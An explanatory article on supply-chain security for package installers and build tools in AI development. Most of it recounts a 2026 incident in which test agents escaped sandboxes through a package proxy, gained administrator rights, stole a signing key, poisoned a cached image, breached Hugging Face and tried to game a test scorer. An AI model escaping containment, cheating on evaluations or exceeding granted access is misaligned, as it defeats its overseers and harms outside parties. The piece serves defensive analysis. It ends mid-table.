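# Supply-chain security of package installers and build tools in AI development environments

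## How packages are installed and software is built

Software supply-chain security is the branch of computer security that deals with code written by other people and with the tools and services that deliver it. Nearly all programs include code that their own developers didn't write, and much of it comes in packages. A package is a bundle of code published under a name and version number for others to install. A package that other software needs is a dependency of that software, and dependencies can have dependencies of their own. Registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, store and distribute packages. Developers use a package manager, such as pip for Python or the program also named npm for JavaScript, which chooses, downloads and installs packages.

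Installing other people's packages saves developers a lot of work, but it also lets strangers put code on their machines. GitHub, which hosts code and develops npm, describes a year of attacks in which attackers used credentials stolen from one project to get into the next, spreading malware to hundreds of open-source projects. AI development is exposed to these attacks because AI systems that write code install packages to run it, and the companies that train and test those systems have to supply the packages. In 2025 and 2026, both outsiders and AI models under test attacked developers through packages.

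### One install command

An invented Python program downloads rainfall readings, charts them and saves the chart as a PDF. Its developer has listed three direct dependencies with the made-up names `rainfetch`, `plotkit` and `pdfpress`, each with a range of acceptable versions such as "2.0 or later". She runs one install command. According to pip's documentation, pip then works in four stages: it reads the requirements, works out exactly what to install, builds any packages that still need building, and puts the files in place.

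To decide what to install, an installer first looks for the newest version of each package that fits the range the project allows. The publisher of `plotkit` can therefore change what the project installs by releasing a new version. If version 2.9 fits the range and comes out tonight, tomorrow's install will fetch it, even though nobody on the project has looked at it.

When pip installs a package, it can search several registries, such as PyPI and a company's private one. It gives none of them priority and takes the best match by version number. It may therefore install a stranger's package from PyPI instead of a company's private package with the same name. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, suffered an attack of this kind. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) recounts how a public package replaced one of PyTorch's internal dependencies and copied login keys and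 other settings from the machines of people who had run the standard install.

A package's dependencies can have dependencies of their own, which pip must also install. pip's *Dependency Resolution* uses the example of a package `tea` that needs `spoon`, `hot-water` and `tea-leaves`. pip does not have this list when the run starts and has to download packages to get it, level by level. According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, some packages come ready-made and others come as source code, and pip has to build a source package before it can find its dependencies. Building runs code that the publisher wrote, so a stranger's code can run while pip is still working out what to install, even in a dry run, which installs nothing.

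The files come straight from the registry or, in many companies, from a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries for machines without internet access and keeps copies for later requests. Those machines are often sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate the code running in them from the host machine and the network. Egress is the network traffic that leaves such an environment, or a route by which it can leave. With a proxy, an operator can close every egress route except the one to the proxy, which has an internet connection and accepts requests from inside the sandbox.

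pip can compare each download with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content of a file. Where the hash comes from makes all the difference. PyPI supplies one with each download link, and pip's *Secure installs* warns that this catches damaged downloads and is no useful guard against tampering: somebody who can swap the file at its source can probably swap the hash as well. Real protection needs hashes that the project stored earlier on its own side, and by default pip asks for none. A developer who switches on hash checking normally has to give an exact version and a hash for every package, indirect ones included, because a single unhashed package would be enough to let bad code in.

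A lockfile records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, usually with hashes. It replaces a range such as "2.0 or later" with a single version, such as 2.8, so a new release no longer changes what gets installed. The hash fixes the contents of that version. Without hashes, according to Debian's copy of pip's guide to repeatable installs, the developer still relies on the registry and on the certificate authorities that vouch for its web address. Even a complete lockfile with hashes guarantees only that the installed files match the ones the developer locked. If version 2.8 was already malicious when it was locked, every later install from that lockfile will be malicious too.

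Last come install scripts. An install script is code inside a package that runs automatically when somebody installs the package. It can be any executable file, and it runs with the user's rights, so it can read her documents and saved keys and use her network connection. npm's *scripts* page tells publishers that they should almost never need one, and that the only valid use is compiling code which must match the machine it will run on. (If an administrator runs npm, the scripts get the rights of whoever owns the project folder. That helps little inside a container where the administrator account owns everything.)

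Until July, npm ran the install scripts of every dependency, including indirect ones, without asking. GitHub has called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Version 12 of npm changed the default, and a dependency's scripts now run only if the project has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Machines with older versions keep the old behaviour. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*, the vulnerability researcher Paul McCarty also fears that developers will approve any script that blocks a build. A malicious package doesn't need an install script, because its code runs as soon as the program uses it, but a script lets the attacker run code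 sooner.

### Counting the publishers

How many people has the developer trusted by now? *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), a study of Python libraries written to have no dependencies at all, has a workable way to count. Install into an empty environment, list every package that arrives, and collect the distinct maintainer accounts behind them. Each account is a point of trust, since whoever takes it over could put code into everything downstream. For the rainfall project, with letters for accounts, the count might go like this:

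| Package | Needed by | Accounts able to publish it | Distinct accounts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rainfetch` | the project | A | 1 |
| `webcall` | `rainfetch` | B, C | 3 |
| `retrywait` | `rainfetch` | B | 3 |
| `certbundle` | `webcall` | C, D | 4 |
| `urlsplit` | `webcall` | E | 5 |
| `plotkit` | the project | F, G, H | 8 |
| `numgrid` | `plotkit` | G, I, J | 10 |
| `colornames` | `plotkit` | K | 11 |
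| `fontread` | `plotkit`, `pdfpress` | L | 12 |
| `unzipper` | `fontread` | L, M | 13 |
| `pdfpress` | the project | N | 14 |
| `imagepack` | `pdfpress` | O, P | 16 |

Three lines in a file have brought in twelve packages from sixteen accounts. Only five of the accounts (A, F, G, H and N) are responsible for packages the developer picked, and she has probably never heard of the other eleven.

Suppose, for illustration, that each account had a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one account was compromised would be about 5% for the five accounts and 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, for all sixteen. Real compromises tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because attackers use what they steal from one maintainer to reach the next.

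Real dependency trees are often much bigger than this one. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 packages on PyPI and found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 indirect ones. The second figure counts a package each time it appears in the tree. Counted that way, the rainfall project has eleven indirect dependencies instead of nine. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) reports a mean of 30.9 direct dependencies for npm projects, compared with 4.2 for PyPI projects, and attributes the difference to the JavaScript practice of writing many small, single-purpose packages.

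The best-known count of the maintainers behind each package comes from *Small World with High Risks* (2019). It found that the average npm package relied on code from 40 maintainers and the average popular one on 20, while more than 600 highly popular packages relied on at least 100. The overall average had almost doubled in three years. These figures are old, but more recent dependency counts give no sign that the problem has gone away.

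Sixteen is also an undercount, because the method leaves out pip itself and setuptools, the standard tool for building Python packages and, according to *PyPitfall*, the most depended-upon package on PyPI. It also leaves out whoever runs the registry and the proxy. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for supply-chain security, describes a researcher who ran mirrors of several popular registries. The researcher could have served malicious packages to everyone who used the mirrors, but would not have appeared on any list of maintainers.

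### From source to published package

If the developer now wants to publish the rainfall program as its own package, she will probably use a build pipeline rather than assemble it on her laptop. A build pipeline (also called CI/CD) is an automated system that tests, assembles and publishes software, and it usually holds the credentials to do so. SLSA models a build as one run on a platform shared by many customers, and assumes that each run is independent of the others, which is not always true.

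A pipeline run begins with the source code. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, so this is the first point at which outside code can get in. GitHub describes a common mistake in which a pipeline runs a stranger's proposed change before anyone on the project has accepted it. In June 2026, GitHub changed a default to block the most exploited versions of this mistake unless a project opts back in.

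Next the pipeline fetches a test framework, perhaps some pipeline steps written by third parties, and often a container image (a packaged file system from which an isolated environment starts). It may request the image by a tag, which somebody can later point to a different image, or by a digest, which identifies exact content. It also installs the twelve packages again. Some of these downloads do not go through a package manager. *YUL* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for AI coding agents, notes that the versions of third-party pipeline steps are written directly in a configuration file. No install command runs for these steps, so a safeguard that monitors install commands does not detect them.

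Pipelines save time by caching files from earlier runs. If a run that tests a stranger's proposed change can write to the cache, and the run that publishes releases reads from it, the stranger can tamper with the release through the cache, even if the two runs are otherwise separate. GitHub says attackers have commonly used this method, and since June 2026 it has restricted what less trusted runs can change in a shared cache.

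In the last step, publishing, the pipeline has to prove to the registry that it acts for the developer. Many pipelines do this with a secret token that stays valid for a long time. Other programs in the same job, even an install script in `unzipper`, may be able to read that token. So besides bringing in outside code, as the earlier steps do, the pipeline can leak the developer's own authority to publish. According to GitHub, attackers who have compromised one package look for credentials next, because a credential that can publish lets them compromise many more projects.

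If the process succeeds, the package appears in the registry under the developer's name. Anyone who installs it trusts seventeen accounts, the developer's and the sixteen in the table.

### Four kinds of attack

The easiest attack is to publish a package under a misleading name and wait for someone to install it. The name either resembles a familiar one or matches one that somebody expects to exist. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) explains that this takes little effort because the attacker needs no access to the imitated project's code or accounts. SLSA's example is a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a JavaScript build tool.

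When a publisher is hijacked, an attacker controls the account that publishes a correctly named package. The *Taxonomy* lists several ways to gain that control, including deceiving a maintainer, reusing a leaked password and breaking into the maintainer's computer. At Codecov, which makes tools for measuring software tests, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where customers downloaded the real one. Checking names carefully does not prevent this kind of attack. The newest-version rule makes it worse, because every project with an open version range then receives the attacker's release.

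An attacker who compromises a build system can add malicious code to the finished software without changing its source code, so reviewing the source won't reveal the attack. At SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, attackers got into the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build.

The fourth kind exploits a flaw in the software that installs or serves packages, such as a package manager, registry or proxy. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) reports one in the npm installer. A dependency fetched from a Git repository instead of the registry could run code even if the user had turned install scripts off. Version 12 refuses these dependencies unless the user allows them. Defenders have to treat unknown and known flaws differently. An unknown flaw, or zero-day, is one that has no patch and that the people who must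 fix it have had no notice of. A known flaw, or n-day, is one that somebody has publicly disclosed, usually with a patch, but that may remain on machines nobody has patched.

The four do not cover every threat. A publisher can be malicious from the start, as with SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that SLSA lists among its cases, though SLSA states that it does not directly address this threat. In practice, one of the four can also lead to another, as when a hijacked package steals a credential from a build pipeline and the attacker uses it to compromise the next publisher.

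### What changes when AI systems do the installing

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own to finish a programming task. The four kinds of attack apply to it as they do to a human developer, but a human may hesitate over an odd package name. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes how, from a certain level of autonomy, the agent itself picks the dependency, adds it to the project's list and installs it. Language models also sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code, a form of the attack by misleading name called slopsquatting.

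Agents are weakest at rejecting untrusted package registries. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested nine combinations of agent software and model across twelve scenarios in which ordinary project-setup documents contained hostile install instructions. The agents installed from untrusted registries almost unconditionally. Researchers wrote the scenarios, so the result doesn't measure how common hostile setup documents are, but it shows that an agent may follow a document to a source its operator never chose.

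A lockfile fixes package versions in place, which keeps out malicious releases published later. However, if a coding agent chose those versions, the lockfile can also keep a vulnerable one in use, because agents tend to suggest out-of-date versions that may have known flaws. *YUL* aims to fix this tendency.

Repeated installs also increase the chance of downloading a malicious version. A developer may install the rainfall project's packages once a month, while a company that trains or tests a coding model may start the same environment thousands of times, each time in a fresh sandbox. With no lockfile and no cache, 10,000 starts spread over a day result in more than 400 installs every hour. If a malicious version is in a registry for one hour before somebody removes it, the company will install it, while the developer most likely will not.

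Sensible operators route package downloads from thousands of sandboxes through a shared proxy instead of having each sandbox download from the public registry. They often add a shared store of container images and other caches. This reduces egress and saves time, but one bad file in the shared cache can reach every run that requests it, even if the sandboxes are isolated from one another, because they all depend on the same server.

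The last difference is that in AI development, the machines behind a package proxy may not be trustworthy. People who set up a proxy normally worry about what comes in from the internet and trust the machines behind it. But the code in an AI sandbox may come from a capable model that is looking for flaws, sometimes because the test measures that skill. *YUL* cites work that measures how often frontier models escape the containers in which coding agents commonly run. The proxy needs the same scrutiny, since a model with no other way out can still keep sending it requests.

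Human attackers also have reason to target the same server. Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, told Infosecurity Magazine that as npm and PyPI close off the easier attack routes, attackers will turn to private package repositories such as Artifactory and Nexus, which companies use as package proxies.

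## How OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through a package proxy

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes through a package proxy and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The proxy was JFrog's Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran on its own machines. No human attacker took part. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part from GPT-5.6 Sol.

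OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, and nearly everything publicly known about the proxy's role comes from it. The report is OpenAI's account of its own failure, and outsiders have checked only parts of it. On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their assignment excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response.

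### The research environment

OpenAI trained and tested models in what it calls a container-as-a-service environment. Each run got its own isolated container, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access from outside the container, so in principle nothing an agent did inside could change what it could reach. Some tasks were supposed to run without internet access, while others needed packages or a limited browser.

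The containers could not fetch web content or packages themselves. An internal service called WebCache passed on web content under central rules, and another, Artifactory, supplied packages. OpenAI preferred this to letting containers contact public registries because it reduced outside access and made installs more reliable.

To install a package, a run had to log in to Artifactory, and OpenAI deliberately gave many workloads the same credential. Sharing a credential creates risks even when the server gives everyone the same packages. It is hard to tell which run made a request, and revoking the credential to stop one run also cuts off the others that use it. If one agent finds a way to use the credential to gain greater access, every other agent that holds it can do the same.

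Some of those agents had instructions to break software. In ExploitGym, the benchmark at the centre of the incident, a model must write a working attack on a program with a known vulnerability. OpenAI ran the benchmark without the filters that block high-risk hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum hacking ability.

### Why a package proxy can become a way out

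When a sandbox requests a package that the proxy hasn't stored yet, the proxy itself connects to the public registry. At the network's firewall, the traffic looks like an approved server contacting PyPI, even though the sandbox triggered it. This is safe only as long as the operator controls where packages come from and the sandbox can choose only which package to fetch.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that breaks this division by letting a requester make a server fetch an address the requester chooses. It usually arises because the server builds the address partly from the request and doesn't properly check where it leads. Package servers have many places where this mistake can occur. Artifactory handles packages for several programming languages as well as container images, and each format has its own rules for locating files. A registry's index may also point to a download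 on a different host, so the proxy can't just refuse every address outside the registry's own. It has to tell proper referrals from improper ones in each format it supports.

When the check fails, the server fetches the page and returns it, giving the sandbox internet access without any change to its network rules. SSRF can also reach internal services, because the package server sits inside the company's network, where other services may accept requests from it that they would refuse from a sandbox. OpenAI dates the first confirmed case to 12 June, when a request relayed through Artifactory reached one of the server's own internal interfaces. The reply contained only a version number, but the sandbox should not have been able to reach that interface.

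Developers fix SSRF by checking the final destination, after any redirects, against a list of permitted destinations. An operator can enforce a similar list with a firewall around the server, which still helps if the server's own check is wrong.

### From a missing spreadsheet to administrator rights

The first attempt that OpenAI describes took place on 8 May, during a training run on a task unrelated to hacking. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had unintentionally made this impossible because the agent had no internet access. After trying for a long time, the agent attempted server-side request forgery (SSRF) against Artifactory, one of the few tools it could reach. The attempt failed but left a file on the server, where agents had been able to write files since at least 20 April.

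On 26 May, at 18:24 UTC, a relayed request succeeded. OpenAI's list of events is slightly inconsistent, because the 26 May entry already describes access to arbitrary outside hosts, while a 4 June entry records the first request to an arbitrary destination. Also on 26 May, other agents reached Hugging Face through WebCache, the route OpenAI had provided for web content. They used login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and set up a small web relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but the episode suggests that closing Artifactory in May would have left agents with at least one other route to places OpenAI had not intended them to reach.

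A month later the agents gained control of the package server itself. Artifactory uses access tokens, which are signed statements of who the holder is and what the holder may do. The signature is meant to stop people from making their own tokens with administrator rights. Because tokens expire, the server has a function that exchanges an old one for a new one. On 26 June, agents found that an older version of this function did not check signatures properly. Given a forged token with administrator rights, it could return a genuine one with the same rights. Agents needed a valid login to use the function, and the shared credential was enough. The remedy for this kind of flaw is to verify the signature before using anything in the token, and to take the holder's rights from the server's own records.

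Agents started with a credential meant for downloading packages. Once they had administrator rights, they created accounts for themselves and installed plugins, which are add-on scripts that Artifactory runs. By 29 June they could run their own commands on the server, which gave them control of the machine that supplied packages to the sandboxes.

### The early alerts

OpenAI had several chances to notice that its test agents could reach the internet. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw that an agent had internet access it wasn't supposed to have, but OpenAI's report mentions no change to Artifactory in response.

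On 27 June, the day after the agents became administrators, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for responsive network services. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to get into the network, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The staff may have thought the port sweep was part of the hacking test, but the benchmark assigns each agent a particular program to attack, and the company's package server was not one of them.

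The takeover was discovered after the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. While recovering it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised plugins and changed settings, and took the server offline. By then the agents had held administrator rights for almost nine days, and they might have kept those rights longer if they had made fewer requests. Agents in separate runs had also been exchanging messages through the server. Responders had seen this on 27 June, but the leaders of incident response had still not grasped its importance.

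Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes OpenAI's incident response. That emphasis seems right for 27 June. If OpenAI had stopped the run and examined the server that day, it could have found the administrator accounts two weeks before any agent ran a command at Hugging Face.

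The delay may also have affected training. The research model behind most of the July activity was in training while the route through Artifactory was open. OpenAI later found cases in which agents earned reward during training after using parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch, and reward makes a model more likely to repeat what it did. OpenAI lists internet access through Artifactory among the behaviors that developed during this model's training, but has not isolated how much this route contributed. Still, an open route is worse in a training environment than in an ordinary office network, because each successful use can shape the model that OpenAI tests next.

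### The rebuilt server lasts 47 hours

OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online on 6 July at 01:16 UTC. The company had removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. It also reported the token flaw to JFrog. At first the changes seemed to work. Around midday, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the new server and got an error each time.

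OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project. The rebuilt server had by then been online for 46 hours and 50 minutes.

OpenAI attributes the new escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. The repairs of 5 and 6 July had addressed the attack that responders had just found, but agents looking for vulnerabilities could still send requests from their sandboxes to a complicated server with an internet connection.

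On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that housed its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt, even though the agent had already escaped its container. It then reached the internet through Artifactory, the package server, whose traffic the network had to allow.

Agents found more flaws over the following days. On 9 July they obtained year-long access tokens without logging in, so removing the shared credential had not stopped unauthorized access. One workload used another flaw to replace a container image in the server's cache. The new tokens did not grant administrator rights, and the agents' attempts to gain those rights failed until 13 July.

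That day the agents succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the part of Artifactory that handles Ruby packages. The flaw was unsafe deserialisation, in which a program turns stored data back into working objects before checking that the data is safe. This lets a malicious package run code on the server that is meant only to store it. The agents used the flaw to steal the key that Artifactory uses to sign its tokens.

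A stolen signing key is harder to recover from than a stolen password because whoever has it can keep making administrator tokens until the operator replaces the key, even if the operator deletes accounts. On 19 July, agents from a different unreleased model found the key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read, where earlier agents had left it. They used it to make a new token, which Artifactory accepted.

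### Hugging Face, and who noticed first

Outside OpenAI's network, the agents first took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal's own platform was not at fault. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used that program, along with exposed user credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software, to get into the company's live systems. They ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's published reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and names five datasets as the only customer content that the agents accessed. The two companies' timelines differ slightly. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging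 Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face places the first administrator-level command on the Modal customer's machine at 04:01 on 9 July, whereas OpenAI has the first code running there at 08:30. Both date the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. For the escape itself, Hugging Face relies on OpenAI's public statements, so its timeline doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's account of the proxy.

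Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous AI agents and said that it did not know which model powered them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, eleven and a half days after agents had regained internet access. It was for unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts inside OpenAI's infrastructure. According to OpenAI, this activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked for them to be revoked. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them,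 and that on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of what models write while they reason. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already understood, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch the next one. Such a warning might have protected Hugging Face without preventing the escape, since agents had been online for three days before the breach. Somebody would also have had to act on the warning, and on 27 June a human had looked at an alert and let the run continue.

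### Design errors and software flaws

OpenAI's report emphasizes previously unknown vulnerabilities. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the real failure was in the design, because OpenAI isolated its agents and then gave all of them access to one shared component with a network connection. He calls this a classic mistake, of a kind security engineers have known about for decades.

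The distinction affects what an operator should do next, because JFrog can repair a flaw in Artifactory, but only OpenAI could decide who shared a credential and what the server was allowed to reach. The table lists the two kinds of problem separately and shows how far the 6 July rebuild addressed each.

| Weakness | Type | What it gave the agents | After the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential for many workloads | Design | A valid login from which to attack the token function | Gone from new workloads |
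| Write access from sandboxes | Design | A place to leave files that other runs could find | Narrower, but agents could still create folders |
| A live internet connection on the proxy | Design | A way out, once they could control its requests | Still there |
| SSRF | Software | Requests to addresses of their choosing | Early attempts failed, then agents found another flaw |
| Faulty signature check on tokens | Software | Administrator rights on 26 June | Vulnerable functions blocked |
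| Unsafe handling of Ruby packages | Software | Code running on the server and a stolen signing key | Not yet discovered |

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Had Artifactory worked as intended, the shared credential would have let agents download packages and little else, and the server would have contacted only sources OpenAI had approved. Some runs needed packages, and OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

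Between 26 May and 13 July, agents exploited at least four different flaws in a single product. After the second, it was no longer sensible to keep running the same tests behind the same kind of server and hope that it had no third. An operator can assume that unknown flaws exist and arrange the network so that exploiting one isn't enough to reach the internet.

Giving each run its own credential would have made misuse easier to trace and stop. It might not have prevented the takeover of 26 June, because the faulty token function required only a valid login, and a run's own credential would presumably have worked too. Hugging Face also had a problem with shared credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists one with full administrator rights over a group of servers among the company's weaknesses.

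Taking away write access to a caching proxy is hard because the proxy changes what it stores whenever someone requests a package it doesn't yet have, so even a download can leave a trace that others can see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the rebuilt server could create folders in the cache with only the permissions they needed to install packages. They add that Artifactory does not seem designed to keep its users' activity apart. Permissions alone therefore probably can't separate runs, and an operator may need a different server or cache for each group.

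Cutting the proxy's internet connection would have been the most effective defense against this particular escape. Someone would have to collect the packages beforehand on another machine and copy them to a server without internet access. Agents could still use SSRF on that server to reach internal services, or take the server over, but they could no longer use it to fetch pages from the internet. An agent that needed an unexpected package would have to wait or do without it, which seems a minor drawback for a test in which capable models try to break software. OpenAI went further after 20 July and removed Artifactory from the research environment as part of a broader redesign.

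### What the agents were after

All three investigations agree that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but they differ over what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks because they had inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in the timeline that Schneier quotes, describing the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers.

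Wijk and colleagues disagree, and think the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so there was no legitimate solution to steal. Within hours, they had also worked out how to generate the secret string that counts as proof of success. They didn't simply submit it, because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. On this account, the agents wanted to learn how to get past that check, which the researchers believe OpenAI had not switched on.

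In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports a slightly wider mix of reasons. In their written reasoning, agents most often said they joined to learn about the scorer. Others joined to find solutions to particular tasks, or to obtain credentials and infrastructure that the agents could share.

The METR and Redwood account deserves more weight than Hugging Face's on this question because Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face had to infer a motive from commands and from the data that the agents opened. The five datasets appear to contain test challenges and solutions, which would interest an agent on either theory. However, Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable, and a model's written reasoning may not show everything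 that drives its behaviour. OpenAI had access to the same kind of material and drew on their investigation, yet its report describes the agents as looking for solutions. Perhaps OpenAI was simplifying, since it treats both aims as forms of cheating.

The scoring rules may have encouraged the agents to cheat. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. Knox considers this a probable contributing cause, but nobody has checked by rerunning the test with a penalty for cheating.

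The case of 8 May matters more to someone who runs a package proxy than the dispute over answers and scorers does. The agent needed some files for a spreadsheet, could not download them, and tried the package server instead. It had no scorer to fool or answer key to steal, so keeping test solutions off the internet would not have stopped it.

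## The container image swapped inside a trusted cache

On 9 July, while some of OpenAI's test agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, another agent used it to replace a container image that OpenAI's tests relied on. It made Artifactory store a substitute, which the agents had prepared, under the trusted image's name. The swap took place entirely inside Artifactory's cache, so nobody had to tamper with the registry that the trusted image came from. OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face and knows of no damage from it.

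### Tags and digests

According to Google Cloud's *About container image digests*, the file system in a container image comes in layers, which are compressed archives that the container software stacks in a fixed order. A configuration object holds settings such as environment variables and the program to run at startup. A short text document called the manifest lists the configuration and all the layers. (An image built for several kinds of processor can also have an index, which lists a manifest for each kind.)

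The manifest identifies each part by its digest, a hash of the part's exact content. The digest of the whole image is the hash of the manifest, or of the index if there is one. Changing one byte in a layer changes that layer's digest. The manifest must then list the new digest, so its own hash changes too. A single digest, usually 64 characters long, therefore identifies the exact content of every file in the image.

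Developers often ask for an image by tag instead, since a tag like `v1.0.1` is easier to read. But a publisher can move a tag to a different image. Google Cloud describes a team that fixes a small bug and publishes the result under the old tag. New containers may then start from either the old image or the new one, even though nobody has edited their settings. A security scan's result also applies only to the image scanned, and the tag may have moved since.

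### One request, two decisions

When a machine asks a proxy for an image, the proxy uses the text of that request to determine both where the image belongs in its own storage and, if it has no copy yet, which outside address to fetch it from.

A caching proxy can store an image under the wrong name if its storage code and download code read the same request by different rules. Suppose an attacker has published an image called `junk` and wants to replace one called `rainbase`. The attacker writes a request that the storage code reads as `rainbase` and the download code reads as `junk`, so the proxy fetches `junk` and stores it as `rainbase`. This is called cache poisoning. Anyone who later asks for `rainbase` gets the attacker's image, because the proxy already holds an image under that name and does not need to contact the registry.

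Cache poisoning affects people who request the image later, whereas server-side request forgery, the flaw that gave the agents internet access, returns a page only to whoever sent the request. Cache poisoning is also hard to spot from outside, because the tag at the registry still points to the genuine image and an operator who checks there will find nothing wrong.

Developers can fix this kind of flaw by having the proxy parse each request once, convert it to a single unambiguous name, and use that name for both storage and download. The proxy can reject any request that could be interpreted in more than one way.

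### The swap of 9 July

The agents first needed a place outside OpenAI from which Artifactory could fetch their image. At 18:14 UTC, they found leaked login details for someone else's account at a file-storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Their first confirmed image upload to that account came 45 minutes later.

One agent then exploited a vulnerability now publicly identified as CVE-2026-66384. Its request made Artifactory download the manifest and layers from the agents' account but cache them under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

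Each agent in these tests has to break into a target container. If the target had started from the swapped image, whose contents the agent controlled, the agent could have run any command there and completed its task.

For that to happen, OpenAI's test system had to create or restart the target and fetch the image from Artifactory. OpenAI confirmed that the agents had published their image and that Artifactory had stored it under the trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the image, which is reassuring but does not prove that none did. The ExploitGym runs continued until 19 July, so the swapped image may have been available for up to ten days.

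OpenAI says a new or restarted target could have fetched the image and run it automatically. So the tests apparently did not check this image against a previously recorded digest. The agent was aiming for its own target, but other tests that pulled the same CyberGym image from Artifactory could also have received the swapped one.

### Other cache-poisoning flaws in Artifactory

JFrog had fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2024-6915, two years earlier. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, found it and reported it on 29 July 2024. According to GitHub Security Lab (2024), JFrog released a fix a week later, and only servers with at least one proxy repository were vulnerable.

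Stepankin explains the cause in GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories*, a study of servers that supply packages to the Java build tool Maven. Artifactory ignored part of the requested path when it named the stored file, but sent the whole path to the public registry. Some registries, including npm and Docker, simplified the path and arrived at a different package, while PyPI and Maven Central did not. A company's proxy was therefore exposed partly because of how a registry that neither the company nor JFrog controlled handled the path.

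Stepankin demonstrated this with two tiny npm packages, `is-even` and `is-odd`. He replaced the stored description of `is-even` with that of `is-odd`, then installed `is-even` through Artifactory. The npm client displayed a warning that the names didn't match, but still downloaded and ran the package.

An attacker didn't need permission to publish on the company's server. A proxy will fetch and store a stranger's package if someone requests it, and many servers accept requests without a login. Such a package does little harm under its own name, because no project requests it. The flaw let the attacker give it a name that projects did request. For customers who couldn't update, JFrog suggested turning off anonymous access or removing the anonymous account's permission to add to the cache. Either step would do little to protect an AI developer whose sandboxes all have valid logins.

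In August 2026, JFrog published advisories for the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used and for two others that could put untrusted content in the cache:

| Flaw | Published | Access needed | Possible effect | JFrog's rating |
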